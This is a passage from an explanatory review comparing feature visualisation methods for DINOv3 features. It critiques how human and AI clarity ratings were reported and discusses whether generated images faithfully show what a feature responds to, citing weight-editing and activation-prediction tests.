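Zhou and colleagues compared three methods on 100 randomly chosen features that reach high activations. They tuned each method so that its images activated the feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet images that activate it most. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic estimates of image quality. Four people and two AI models also looked at four images per feature without knowing which method had produced them, described what the images had in common, and scored how clear the common element was from 1 to 4.

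| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Mean of four people | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

EnergyDPS comes first on every measure of quality or clarity. On NRQM, though, it is practically level with DiffExplainer, and both are well above MACO. (The article's text has this the wrong way round.)

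The published human averages are slightly different: 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92. These match the first three people's scores and leave out the fourth's. Including the fourth doesn't affect EnergyDPS's lead, but it puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer. The individual scores also vary widely:

| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 |
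| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 |

All four people preferred EnergyDPS to MACO, so the ranking is fairly believable. The size of the advantage is not reliable, because much of it comes from person 3, who gave MACO almost the lowest possible score throughout. Person 1 found MACO's images nearly as clear as those from EnergyDPS.

This is also a preprint in which researchers tested their own method, and its description of MACO, one of the competing methods, doesn't match the 2023 original. Zhou and colleagues expand the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and say the method optimises pixels directly, whereas the 2023 method optimises phases and keeps the magnitudes fixed. If they tested what they describe, the comparison leaves out MACO's main idea. They also didn't test VITAL or have anyone rate the most activating photographs, which had beaten idealised images in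 most earlier experiments with people.

EnergyDPS's advantage over MACO also depends on the layer. In an earlier layer, EnergyDPS scored 0.719 on QualiCLIP, compared with 0.444 for MACO. In a later layer, their QualiCLIP scores were nearly equal, at 0.428 and 0.427, but EnergyDPS still had a large lead on NRQM.

A smaller experiment compared features with what Zhou and colleagues call neurons, presumably single channels. EnergyDPS made images for 100 of each, and GPT-5.4 gave the images an average score of 2.90 for features and 2.24 for neurons. Scores passed a cut-off of 2.5 for 74% of the features and 28% of the neurons. This supports the use of learned features, though the scores came from a single AI rater.

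Finding the ImageNet photographs that most activate a feature took 4,252 seconds, compared with 96 seconds per image for EnergyDPS and 48 for the MACO baseline. But a single pass through ImageNet can record the top photographs for every feature at once, so the search takes little time per feature when studying thousands of them.

### Clear pictures of what?

The ratings measure whether four images have something visible in common, not whether the feature responds to it. For a feature that responds to a fine grid of lines, a generator might produce four convincing images of fences. Raters would give the set a 4, even though the generator added the posts and grass.

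Zhou and colleagues guided images with both a feature's activation and CLIP's estimate of how well the image matched a description of a great white shark. As they increased the weight of the description, the content changed completely, while the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They present this as a warning against adding a text objective, but it applies to diffusion models too, because the generator's biases can also fill in content that the activation leaves open.

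They also replaced the ImageNet generator with one trained on 70,000 pictures of faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.579 to 0.479, and NRQM barely moved, from 6.78 to 6.74. They interpret the drop in QualiCLIP as evidence that a narrow generator distorts the explanation. But 0.479 is still higher than MACO's score, even though a generator trained only on faces can hardly depict wings and mesh well. The quality scores evidently depend more on how polished the images look than on whether they describe the feature.

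Fel and colleagues left methods with learned priors out of their comparison because these would inevitably score as more natural. Görgün and colleagues consider diffusion a promising way to make the images more realistic but warn that it could make them less faithful to the network.

A weaker prior can produce an image full of high-frequency texture, which may contain exactly what excites the feature but in a form that no viewer can recognise. Zhou and colleagues argue that natural images are a reasonable compromise because DINOv3 learned from them and people can understand them. They concede that their method may still favour plausible pictures over unnatural-looking evidence that the network uses.

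Making images for the same feature with two generators trained on different photographs could reduce the uncertainty. Content that appears in both sets of images is more likely to come from the feature. Erasing the posts from the fence and measuring the activation again would also help.

### Features that make predictions

A more direct check is to change the network. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten categories. Gradient ascent on one feature turned random noise into round shapes and then into objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Flovik then used the features to edit the classifier's final weights. To suppress a feature, the edit replaces each weight w with

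w × max(0, 1 − α|c|)

where c is the feature's contribution to the channel that the weight multiplies, and α is the strength of the edit. With α = 1 and c = 0.5, the weight is halved, while a channel with c = 0 is unaffected.

Suppressing the feature for churches reduced the classifier's accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other categories. In a photograph of a golf ball and a church, the same edit changed the classifier's answer from "church" to "golf ball". This confirms that the feature matters for recognising churches. It is weaker evidence about the optimised image, because these features lie just before the output and mostly correspond to single categories, so one could have predicted the same effect from the category's name.

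A feature for towers, which Flovik identified from photographs, was more informative. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are tall and column-shaped, but not on churches, which have other distinctive features.

Hidden features of DINOv3 have no category scores to check, but one can ask whether a picture helps to predict the feature's activation on new photographs. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Instead of idealised images, it used its edited reconstructions, in which one learned feature is stronger or weaker than in the original photograph. An AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, then had to say which of two similar photographs activates the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the percentages of correct answers for DINOv3 on photographs of birds, cars and ImageNet categories:

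| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| The same, plus edited reconstructions | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All of the images | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The generated images improved the predictions by one or two points for birds and cars, where many features differ only in details such as the density of a pattern. On ImageNet they made the predictions worse. Adding ordinary photographs that weakly activate the feature helped more in all three cases, by about six points for birds and cars, and these photographs take almost no effort to find.
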